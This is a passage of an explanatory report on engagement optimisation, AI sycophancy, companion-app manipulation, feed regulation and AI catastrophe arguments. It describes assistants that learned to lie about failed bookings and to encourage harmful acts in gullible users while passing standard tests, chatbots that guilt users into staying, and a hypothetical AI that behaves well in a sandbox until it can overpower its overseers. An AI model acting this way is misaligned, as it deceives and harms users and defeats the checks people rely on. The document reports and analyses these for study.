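OpenAI's account is weak evidence about the cause, because the company changed several things together, called its explanation an early assessment, and gave no figures for the effect of the thumbs signal. The account is much better evidence that users approved of the version in testing, since OpenAI had little to gain by admitting this about a version it then had to withdraw. One possible explanation is that people enjoy a flattering answer but tire of constant flattery. This fits OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company said it had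 "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Learning which users to mislead

Users noticed the April update because it flattered so many of them. A system that misled only a few would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce such a system.

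The researchers began with a small, safety-trained model from Meta and had other language models play its users. They repeatedly trained the assistant on the simulated users' positive or negative feedback, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. An assistant with a faulty booking tool learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets, because they rated it badly when it admitted the error and could not see that the booking had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, the assistant learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted support for them.

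At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded this encouragement, which the researchers considered unrealistic. They then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers report that it did so even without being told which users were gullible.

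Averages can easily miss such behaviour. If 2% of users were gameable and an assistant gave harmful advice to all of them and nobody else, about 20 in 1,000 typical conversations would be harmful. A standard test that omits the relevant personal details might produce none. When Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% gameable users, its scores were no different from before training.

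Attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often worked better. But in the booking case, the assistant trained on filtered data stopped lying about tickets and began to talk users out of travelling.

These results depend on the simulated users' reactions, and nobody has shown that real ratings would have the same effect. Some evidence suggests that real users reward questionable conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave more favourable thumbs ratings than average to conversations with Claude that had "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of undermining a person's own beliefs, values or choices. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and there is no record of how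 the same users would have rated better answers, so they may have liked something else about these conversations.

### What agreeable advice does to people

An experiment on people can show whether sycophancy harms users or merely irritates them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The forum may have been wrong about some of these disputes, but the models also endorsed 47% of actions in a separate set that included deception and lawbreaking.

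These tests took place between March and August 2025, according to a preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The models included GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August with changes meant to reduce sycophancy.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the bot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. In the other two experiments, people imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies, compared with the critical ones, changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

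| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, by about 9% in the live conversations, and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. Being told that a reply came from an AI made people trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

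The experiment had no neutral bot, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often mistook replies intended as neutral for approval. Some participants in the live conversations may also have been in the right, which would make their reluctance to apologise reasonable. The evidence of dependence is weaker than the study's title suggests, because it is based on what people said they would do after one conversation. Participants in the screen-time experiments used their apps more than they had planned, but no one in this study did so with an assistant.

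Fortune (2026) reported that none of the companies whose models the researchers had tested commented directly on the study.

### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend, partner or confidant. Many users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the software a clear signal that they want to stop. A feed seldom receives such a signal. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how six popular apps responded to these goodbyes.

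Researchers had a language model play the user in 200 conversations with each companion app. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving. The tactics included ignoring the goodbye and writing as if the companion were physically holding the user back.

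| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then choose a goodbye message. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five tactics, and participants could then leave or carry on. After a polite farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. The other four tactics also kept people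 longer than the polite farewell did, but not as long as the hint.

Statistical tests linked the extra messages to curiosity or anger, depending on the tactic, and not to enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many participants were just being polite. These replies would appear as engagement in a message log, although the users had just said they wanted to stop.

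A minute and a half is a small loss, and the experiment doesn't show whether it adds up over months of use. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon an app, so the tactics may be bad for business in the long run. The audit also doesn't show that anyone designed the replies to keep users. A company might have trained its model on records of long conversations, or the model might have imitated clingy characters from fiction. The cause matters in deciding who is to blame, but it doesn't change the effect on a user who is trying to leave.

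### Whether approval is a safer target than engagement

Developers can reasonably object to the comparison with feeds, because a thumbs-up is a judgment and so is closer to a stated preference than a click is. In many tasks it is also an informed judgment. A programmer whose code crashes knows that the answer was bad, even if it was flattering. Someone who pays a fixed monthly fee wants useful answers, and the company pays for the computing time each extra message uses, so a short correct answer can suit both the user and the company. The Netflix engineer who defended subscription services made a similar argument.

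This reply is convincing for work that users can check, but less so for personal advice, where the consequences may take months to appear and the user never sees the other answer. Approval also may not be so separate from engagement. The participants who received sycophantic advice rated it more highly and were more willing to come back, and OpenAI considered usage patterns alongside ratings when it tested the GPT-4o update.

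Subscriptions give users limited protection, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because a customer may keep paying even when a more candid service would be better for her. At the time of the audit, Replika and Character.ai sold premium features and carried no advertisements, yet more than a quarter of their replies to users' goodbyes were manipulative.

Advertising gives a company another reason to prolong conversations, and it creates the same conflict of interest that Google's founders described in 1998. A search engine can label a sponsored link and list other results below it, but an assistant that recommended a sponsor's product within its advice would leave the user with less to compare. Among the six companion apps, two of the three with advertisements had the highest rates of manipulative replies, but the third, Chai, had the second lowest, after Flourish. Six apps are too few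 to separate the effect of advertising from other differences between them.

OpenAI promised in 2025 to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate rating, but harder to measure. The company would need to hear from the café owner a year later, and she might not remember what the assistant had told her. YouTube faced the same difficulty when it tried to measure "quality watch time". OpenAI also said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, a rule that would have applied to the April update.

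### Systems that write their own material

A feed that rewards provocation depends on publishers and political parties to supply it, and they need time to learn what ranks well. Training changes an assistant's text directly, without such suppliers. This makes it easier to say who is responsible for an answer and can make correction faster. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery overnight by changing an instruction, whereas Facebook's staff were still adjusting the weight of the "angry" emoji years after introducing it.

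People also tell an assistant things that a feed could only infer from their behaviour. A user who says that she is lonely, or that she always trusts her therapist, may get better help. But in Williams and colleagues' simulations, similar details distinguished the users whom the assistant learned to mislead. Users can also mistake an assistant's agreement for an independent opinion. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic bot as "objective" or "fair", and those who thought an adviser more objective were more affected by its flattery.

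Conversation also gives users control that few feeds offer. The listener who wanted calm music had to reject her favourite singer to teach a recommender what she preferred, but someone using an assistant can ask for the strongest objections to her plan. There is some evidence that such requests could help. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of conversations scored by Claude 2's preference model, the model selected less sycophantic answers. But the user has to make the request, and someone who wants encouragement may not think to ask for criticism.

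## Attempts to correct the systems by redesign and by law, 2018–2026

A user can ask a chat assistant for franker advice in one sentence, but feeds have rarely offered such direct control. A user who disliked what she saw depended on the company to notice and act. Companies have tried surveys, quality ratings, buttons and a choice of feeds. In 2026 a jury, a large group of American states and the European Commission all pressed them to do more.

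### Surveys as part of the score

Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) examines two early attempts. YouTube began adding measures of user satisfaction to its system around 2015, and Facebook began adding measures of well-being in 2017. Early in 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook was showing fewer viral videos, and that its changes had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes a day for each of some 1.4 billion daily users.

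So a company can accept a loss of use when its managers decide to. It is harder to say whether users gained, since neither a fall nor a rise in minutes measures satisfaction. Facebook also did not give up on growth, as its staff later credited the new ranking measure of 2018 with increasing the time people spent on the feed.

YouTube's method is easier to follow, because the company explained it in its 2021 post on recommendations. It asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and counts the viewing as "valued" only if they give it four or five. Most people never see or answer the survey, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has to predict the ratings everyone else would have given. It checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training.

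Suppose two videos each hold viewers for ten minutes. Of those who answer the survey, 80% give the first video four or five stars, and 30% give them to the second. Plain watch time treats the videos as equals. If YouTube multiplied the minutes by the share of satisfied viewers, the first would score 8 and the second 3. (YouTube has not published its formula, and this one is only the simplest possible.)

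The method has the weaknesses of any survey. If viewers who regret an evening close the app before the question appears, the model learns mainly from satisfied viewers. Checking the model against withheld answers cannot reveal this bias, because those answers come from the same kind of people. A viewer may also rate a video highly and still wish she had gone to bed instead of watching for a fourth hour, because the stars record only her opinion of the video.

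Stray wants companies to involve the people affected in choosing a measure, and then to use it to judge managers as well as to rank content. Using it to judge managers would matter a good deal at YouTube, where watch time once influenced pay. An engineer whose bonus depends on watch time has a reason to keep the satisfaction term in the ranking formula small.

### Signals other than engagement

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Tom Cunningham, Stray, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected what platforms had learned from such work. They held a one-day workshop with people from industry and universities, then looked for public evidence on each point that came up.

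They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes users more likely to keep coming back. But companies could improve retention further by adding other signals, such as estimates of an item's quality and surveys that ask people whether they want to see it.

A platform can get quality estimates from people. YouTube pays outside evaluators to judge videos against published guidelines, and trains software to extend their judgments to other videos. In late 2019 it reported that changes to its recommendations had reduced Americans' viewing of borderline material, such as videos promoting a false cure, by an average of 70%. The figure covered only viewing that came from recommendations of channels people did not subscribe to, and outsiders could not check it.

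Cunningham and colleagues also found evidence for a cheaper signal, "diverse engagement", which means approval from people who usually differ. A company can measure it from existing records, without judges. Suppose one post gets 100 likes, all from supporters of one party, and another gets 60, half from each side. Counting likes ranks the first post higher, but a formula that rewards agreement between the parties may rank the second higher. However, a bland post can also win approval from everyone.

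Redesigns have reportedly disappointed in two ways. Ranking changes can alter how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but they seldom change broad measures like well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. Few users use the controls they have, although the choices of those who do agree well with surveys and quality ratings.

The case for these signals rests largely on retention, which limits how much they can correct. A company that wants people back next year has good reason to remove content that drives them away, but that goal gives it no reason to remove content that people regret and return for anyway, the kind Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes.

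### Changes that a short test would reject

Even a change that would benefit the company can fail its tests if they end too early. *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), by Meta's data scientists, describes a long trial in which some Facebook users received far fewer notifications, only those the company thought most useful to them. Visits fell at first, but over about a year the loss turned into a gain, and users were more satisfied.

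A plausible explanation is that people who receive many trivial alerts learn to ignore them or switch them all off, while people who receive a few good ones keep opening them. But these habits change slowly, whereas sending fewer alerts reduces visits from the first day.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that sending fewer notifications cuts visits by 4% immediately, and that visits then recover by half a percentage point a month:

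change in visits after t months = −4 + 0.5t

average change since the start = −4 + 0.25t

| Time since the change | Visits, compared with the control group | Average since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | −3.75% | About −3.9% |
| 8 months | 0 | −2% |
| 12 months | +2% | −1% |
| 16 months | +4% | 0 |

An engineer who relied on a two-week test would see a clear loss and drop the idea. Daily visits break even at eight months, but a manager who added up the whole year's visits would still see a loss of 1%. The company needs sixteen months to recover the visits it lost.

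Few teams wait that long. The rest of the product changes in the meantime, and the company has to keep some users on an old version it may already believe is worse. Slow effects are often small, so detecting them takes a large sample.

A test on a sample of users, like the 2020 trial of chronological feeds, also misses any change in what publishers supply. Any improvement in what they supply would come only after a full release, which the disappointing test may have prevented.

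Nobody outside Facebook can say whether a year-long trial would have saved the full version of its "bad for the world" filter, and it may well not have. The notification trial shows that a short test of a change can give the wrong result, but it does not guarantee that changes which serve users will eventually benefit the company.

### Buttons and requests

A control lets the user correct the system herself, provided that it works. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit body behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers and published the results as *Does This Button Work?*

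The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Everyone saw the same button, but the extension sent YouTube a different message depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. It sent a dislike for one group, "not interested" for another, and nothing for a control group. The researchers then used a model trained on human judgments of similarity to count how many later recommendations resembled the rejected videos. Their data included more than half a billion recommendations.

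| Message sent to YouTube | Fewer unwanted recommendations than in the control group |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have seen 100 such videos would still see about 89 after pressing "not interested". YouTube replied that its controls do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could trap people in echo chambers. This is a fair point about politics, since a person who rejects one clumsy speech hasn't asked to stop hearing from that party. It is less persuasive for someone trying to avoid videos about dieting. The most effective button blocks everything from a channel, including videos the user might have liked.

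Shirali modeled a listener who has to teach a recommender, and assumed that pressing a button would send a strong signal. Mozilla's results suggest that the signal was weak on YouTube. If so, teaching the recommender would take longer and more people would give up. This may partly explain why so few people use the controls.

Newer controls require more than a tap. The social network Bluesky lets people choose feeds built by other users, keep several, and switch between them. On Threads, Meta's rival to X, a feature called "Dear Algo" lets users write a post describing what they want more or less of, and the app adjusts their feed for a few days. A language model makes such requests practical because it can compare each post with a sentence like "more pottery, and no quarrels about politics". The 2024 experiment on hostile posts on X showed that such software can reorder a feed as the page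 loads.

A written request has the usual faults of a stated preference. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt Twitter users' timelines from the users' own ratings, the timelines still contained many attacks on the other side. A request does let someone say what she wants while she is calm and have it apply when she is tired, but it lasts only a few days, and then she has to remember to ask again.

### The legal record by November 2026

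A company can undo a voluntary fix whenever it wants. Lawsuits and regulations can force a change, but how much has been proved so far varies greatly from one result to the next.

| 2026 | Matter | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February | European Commission on TikTok's addictive design | Preliminary view, which TikTok denies |
| March | Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent and awards $6 million | Jury finding, upheld by the trial judge in June; the companies plan appeals |
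| July | European Commission on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary view |
| August | Meta and 51 American attorneys general | Proposed settlement, subject to court approval; Meta denies the allegations |
| November | Snap and two teenagers | Settlement during jury selection, with no finding |
| November | European Commission on TikTok's recommender | Preliminary view, which TikTok denies |

### One verdict in Los Angeles

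The March verdict came in one of a series of bellwether cases, which a court picks from a large group to see how juries respond. The outcome does not bind the other plaintiffs, but it helps both sides estimate the value of the thousands of claims still pending from individuals, school districts and local governments. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Jones, 2026) reports that in the next few cases, two more teenagers chosen for trial either settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all the companies.

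Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, of claims against Snapchat's owner, Snap, began in late October. The plaintiffs were a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, who said they had started on YouTube as early as age three and on the other platforms at about nine. They blamed autoplay and infinite scroll, among other features, for their compulsive use. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with them, and Snap settled on 2 November, before its chief executive could testify. The lawyers expect the next trials in March 2027.

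One jury in this series has reached a verdict, in a case about one young woman. Jurors in a California negligence case decide whether the defendant failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure was a substantial factor in the harm. The failure need not have been the only cause, or even the main one, and the plaintiff has to show only that her account is more likely than not to be true. Such a verdict can be right even if the average effect of social media on teenagers is close to zero.

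New Mexico won a separate trial against Meta. The penalty was for what the company had told the public about privacy and moderation, so it is not evidence that Meta's products are addictive.

### What critics of the verdict argue

The companies deny that they designed their products to addict young people. Meta argues that teenagers' mental health has many causes and that nobody can trace it to a single app. The research gives this some support. Experiments on adults have found small average effects, and the effects on teenagers are still disputed. A jury that hears one person's life story in detail, with sympathetic testimony and internal memos, is poorly placed to judge how that life would have gone without Instagram.

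Critics also doubt that design and content can be separated. Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiffs sued over features such as infinite scroll. The critics argue that nobody would scroll for hours through dull posts, so the harm must come from the content, and a claim about scrolling is a way around the law.

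The reply is weaker than it seems, because a design can have an effect of its own even if it needs interesting material to work on. In 2020, researchers gave people a tool for limiting their app use, and use fell by 16%, though the posts stayed the same. But this shows that design affects how long people spend on apps, while the plaintiffs had to prove that it made them ill, and critics have a stronger case on that point.

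A further objection is that a court that punishes a company for its ranking may be punishing it for speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as expression, much like a newspaper editor's choices. The majority expressly left aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do, so the decision does not settle how far the protection extends to a feed ranked by engagement. A company that says its feed merely reflects each user's behaviour has a weaker claim to be making editorial choices.

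Some critics focus on the verdict's consequences. To treat minors differently, a platform has to find out who is a minor, which can mean checking everyone's age and collecting more personal data. Large companies can pay for this and for the lawsuits, but a small rival with a better feed may not be able to. Google, Meta and TikTok sued California in early November over a law that bars social media companies from giving users under 16 access to potentially "addictive features", according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

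### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest case ended in a settlement. A group of 29 states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had built Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children, hidden the risks, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the parties announced a deal eight days later, before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

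The official figure, in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), is up to $17 billion over ten years. Among news reports, KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* gave the lowest total, and Jones later wrote of settlements worth up to $18 billion. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) divides its total into at least $12.1 billion, plus $5 billion if other major platforms adopt comparable protections. This breakdown is consistent with California's share, which the state puts at $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, since the minimum is about 71% of the maximum in both cases.

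The attorneys general of Florida, Texas and New Mexico stayed out of the deal, and Florida's called the payments "peanuts", according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would equal 0.6% to 0.85% of that revenue a year. The money alone would give Meta little reason to change its products, so the design terms matter more.

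These terms apply to users under 18. Only a parent could lift the two main ones.

| Default | At first | If other platforms agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | Two hours | One hour |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Meta would also block notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, stop showing minors the number of likes on posts, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It would have to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Minors could choose a feed that does not use personalised ranking. An independent auditor with wide access to information could take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

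Most of these measures limit how long and when teenagers use the apps. Meta could still rank posts as before for two hours a day, and teenagers who didn't choose the other feed would see whatever the formula put on top. A time limit also applies whether a teenager is watching a cookery lesson or having a quarrel, and it doesn't prevent a bad experience that takes only 20 minutes.

The terms do address two problems that better ranking would not solve. One is self-control, since the limit applies unless a parent removes it, whereas people in the 2020 experiment had to choose their limits. The other is the fear of missing out that Bursztyn and colleagues measured among students. If Instagram closes at midnight for a whole class, no student misses a conversation there by going to sleep.

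But the class can move to TikTok, which is why the terms depend on other companies. Meta's chief legal officer said that the framework's success depended on every other platform following its lead, and named TikTok and YouTube, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). If the other platforms refuse, Meta would pay less and face looser limits. The states also have a reason to pursue those platforms, because $5 billion depends on their following Meta's lead.

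Meta has denied the allegations, and a settlement does not establish whether they are true. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the states and Meta asked the court to turn their agreement into a consent judgment, which a court can enforce. Nobody can know how many parents will lift the limits, or how many children will claim to be adults, until the limits have been in force for some time. Child-safety experts and some former employees have long said that Meta's earlier protections for teenagers were just for show. The auditor is probably the best safeguard against this happening again, because outsiders have seldom been able to see whether a safety feature did anything.

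### The European Commission's preliminary findings

The European Union has regulated the ranking itself more directly. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and to take reasonable steps against them. The European Commission, which enforces the act against these platforms, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Before deciding, the Commission publishes preliminary findings, allows the company to reply, and consults a board of national regulators. The three findings described here are all preliminary.

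In February 2026 the Commission took the view that TikTok had not done enough about infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, as Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. TikTok called this description of its app false.

In July the Commission reached a similar view of Meta. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reported that the Commission had singled out infinite scroll and autoplay, and believed Meta had failed to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including children's. Meta would have to change those features if the finding stood. The company denies similar allegations in the American cases.

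The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November is about what TikTok recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind she sees. The Commission is concerned about videos on sadness, isolation and body image, especially when the viewer is a child or a vulnerable adult.

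According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks TikTok's safeguards fall short because measures to vary the feed do not reduce repetition enough and the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's express request to see less of something.

To illustrate that weighting, suppose a feed gives a video one point for every ten seconds a user is predicted to watch, and subtracts two points if she has pressed "not interested" on similar videos. Suppose she has pressed it on weight-loss videos but still tends to watch them for 40 seconds, and usually watches a drawing lesson for 15. The weight-loss video scores 2 points and the drawing lesson 1.5, so the weight-loss video ranks higher.

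| | Weight-loss video | Drawing lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Points for viewing time | 4 | 1.5 |
| Points for "not interested" | −2 | 0 |
| Score | 2 | 1.5 |
| Score without viewing time | −2 | 0 |

The feed shows her the weight-loss video despite her request. If viewing time earned no points, the feed would show her the lesson instead. The Commission proposes that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

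Of all the measures demanded in 2026, this would change the objective most directly, but it would remove viewing time, the one signal that every viewer gives on every video. People press a button on perhaps one TikTok video in twenty, so there would be much less information about users who rarely do, and their recommendations would probably be worse at first. Likes are a form of engagement too, and someone with an eating disorder may like the videos that harm her. A milder remedy would keep viewing time in the score but let an explicit refusal override it. In the example, raising the penalty from two points to three would be enough.

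TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company said it has a strong record of protecting its users and gives them direct control over what they see. Engadget notes that a separate finding against TikTok in July concerned the privacy of minors' accounts, which is irrelevant to whether the feed works against its viewers.

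### Why hardly anyone turns the ranking off

The same act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on a profile of the user. TikTok's version shows popular videos from the user's region and elsewhere. Only about 0.2% of TikTok users reportedly choose it.

A defender of TikTok could reasonably conclude from this that 99.8% of users don't want the alternative, even though it is free, and that regulators are protecting people from something they have chosen.

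But the figure combines two things, how many people would prefer the other feed and how many of those people find the setting and bother to change it:

share who switch = share who would prefer it × share of those who find it and act

If everyone who wanted the other feed had switched, demand for it would be 0.2%. If only one in 25 had switched, demand would be 5%, and if only one in 100 had, it would be 20%. Most people leave most settings alone, and Cunningham and colleagues found that few users touch ranking controls, so demand is probably higher than 0.2%, but the percentage who switched isn't enough to work out how much higher.

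The choice is also narrow. A person who turns off personalisation on TikTok loses the drawing lessons along with the weight-loss videos and gets whatever is popular. She may sensibly refuse that and still want a feed that stops showing her what she rejects. A feed that uses no profile is not necessarily good either, since the chronological feeds of 2020 contained untrustworthy content.

A platform could quite easily test whether users stay with a personalised feed because they like it or out of inertia. It could ask a random sample of new users to choose a feed before they see any videos, with neither option preselected, and ask them again after they have tried both for a month. If nearly all of them chose the personalised feed both times, TikTok's defenders would have a strong case. Use of the option in Meta's settlement will be hard to interpret in the same way, because teenagers will have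 to look for it.

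## How these harms differ from accounts of AI catastrophe

When a court or regulator orders a company to change its feed, the company's engineers can rewrite the weights or switch the ranking off, and nothing in the software prevents them. Writers who fear an AI catastrophe describe a future in which people have lost that power. They disagree about how people would lose it, so feeds may be good evidence for one account and irrelevant to another.

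### A planner that waits

The best-known account is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's reconstruction of its main argument, identifies three claims. A superintelligent machine could take control of any resources on Earth, including people. Its intelligence would not determine its goal. Whatever its goal, it would probably have reason to keep itself running, protect that goal and acquire resources, as the paperclip machine does.

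Bostrom also explains how such a machine might get past careful people. He imagines that automated cars and military robots make fewer mistakes as they become more capable, so people conclude from good data that smarter systems are safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. It behaves better as they make it smarter, so they let it out. But a machine with the wrong goal also has good reason to behave well while it is weak, since people could shut it down. Once it is strong enough to win, it turns on them without warning. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

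The turn can happen without a long deception. In another of his examples, an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money, and the sponsor is more pleased as the AI improves. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If nobody can stop it by then, it goes ahead. Otherwise it may hide the idea until nobody can.

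Until the electrodes appear, this story resembles one about engagement, where a measure and the real aim rise together for a while and then diverge. Something similar happened when YouTube counted views, but the company noticed the misleading thumbnails and changed the measure. The sponsor faces a machine that has anticipated the correction and prepared for it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach a similar conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), starting from how companies train AI. They argue that training rewards outward behaviour and gives developers little control over the drives that produce it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they think an AI that gains more power than it had in training might find that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness.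 Or its drives might lead it to something as different from human flourishing as the sweetener sucralose is from sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares also address the hope that such a machine would trade with people or leave them alone, a topic listed in *Resources for Chapter 5* on the book's website.

Korinek and Balwit would call the fault critics find in feeds a failure of social alignment, because a feed raises engagement, as its owner intended, but lets down its users. Yudkowsky and Soares instead fear a failure of direct alignment, in which a company trains a system to pursue one goal and gets a system that pursues another. Companies could give every feed an objective that served its users perfectly and still not know how to give a superintelligent machine the goal they had chosen.

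The legal site Lawfare considers the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that a claim about what current training methods produce should come with evidence from current models, and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer none.

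### Losing control to what can be measured

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubts that catastrophe will come from a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. Part I begins by comparing two tasks: persuading a voter named Bob to vote for Alice, and helping him decide whether he should. A campaigner can persuade Bob by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error is little use in helping him decide, because no quick measurement shows whether he has decided well. Machine learning helps far more with persuasion, since software can test huge numbers of strategies against a measurable result.

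Christiano, who works on AI alignment, extends this argument to companies that raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and to police forces that reduce complaints by suppressing them. In his account, people notice for a while and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complex, people need AI to choose the measures too, and they judge that AI by something easy to measure as well. Eventually, anyone who attempts a large reform meets opposition from millions of systems pursuing simple goals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

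Part II adds systems that seek influence for themselves. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well to get it. If people then favour systems that seem well behaved, they reward systems for being good at appearing that way. Such systems might be useful for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could leave society unable to recover if many of them failed together, and the systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

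Readers have often taken Part I to be about narrow tools, each harmless in itself, that leave people comfortable but irrelevant. Read that way, it is close to a theory of social media feeds. A Vox article described it similarly, and a commenter complained that Christiano's wording led readers to think that no robot armies would seize control. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated how the story ends. He expected machines to take over soon after the events of Part I, perhaps within about a year, but had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to act.

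Another researcher had published a long rebuttal that assumed Part I was about narrow systems under competitive pressure. He later added a note saying that Christiano seemed not to have meant this, and that he no longer fully endorsed his own criticism. Christiano had told him that the argument did not depend on the systems being narrow, and that the systems in both parts have a detailed understanding of the world. People do the trial and error, choosing a system for its results without understanding how it gets them. A feed tuned by A/B tests is selected the same way, but it has nothing like the understanding that Christiano assumes.

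Part of the rebuttal still holds after this correction. To learn which kinds of extortion go unpunished, a system would need feedback that arrives months later. A system flexible enough to manage without such feedback might also be flexible enough to follow a vague instruction to help people. Christiano replied that a system trained on tasks lasting from seconds to months might well pursue the same easily measured goals over years. Neither of them could point to an existing system that settled this. Christiano also thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

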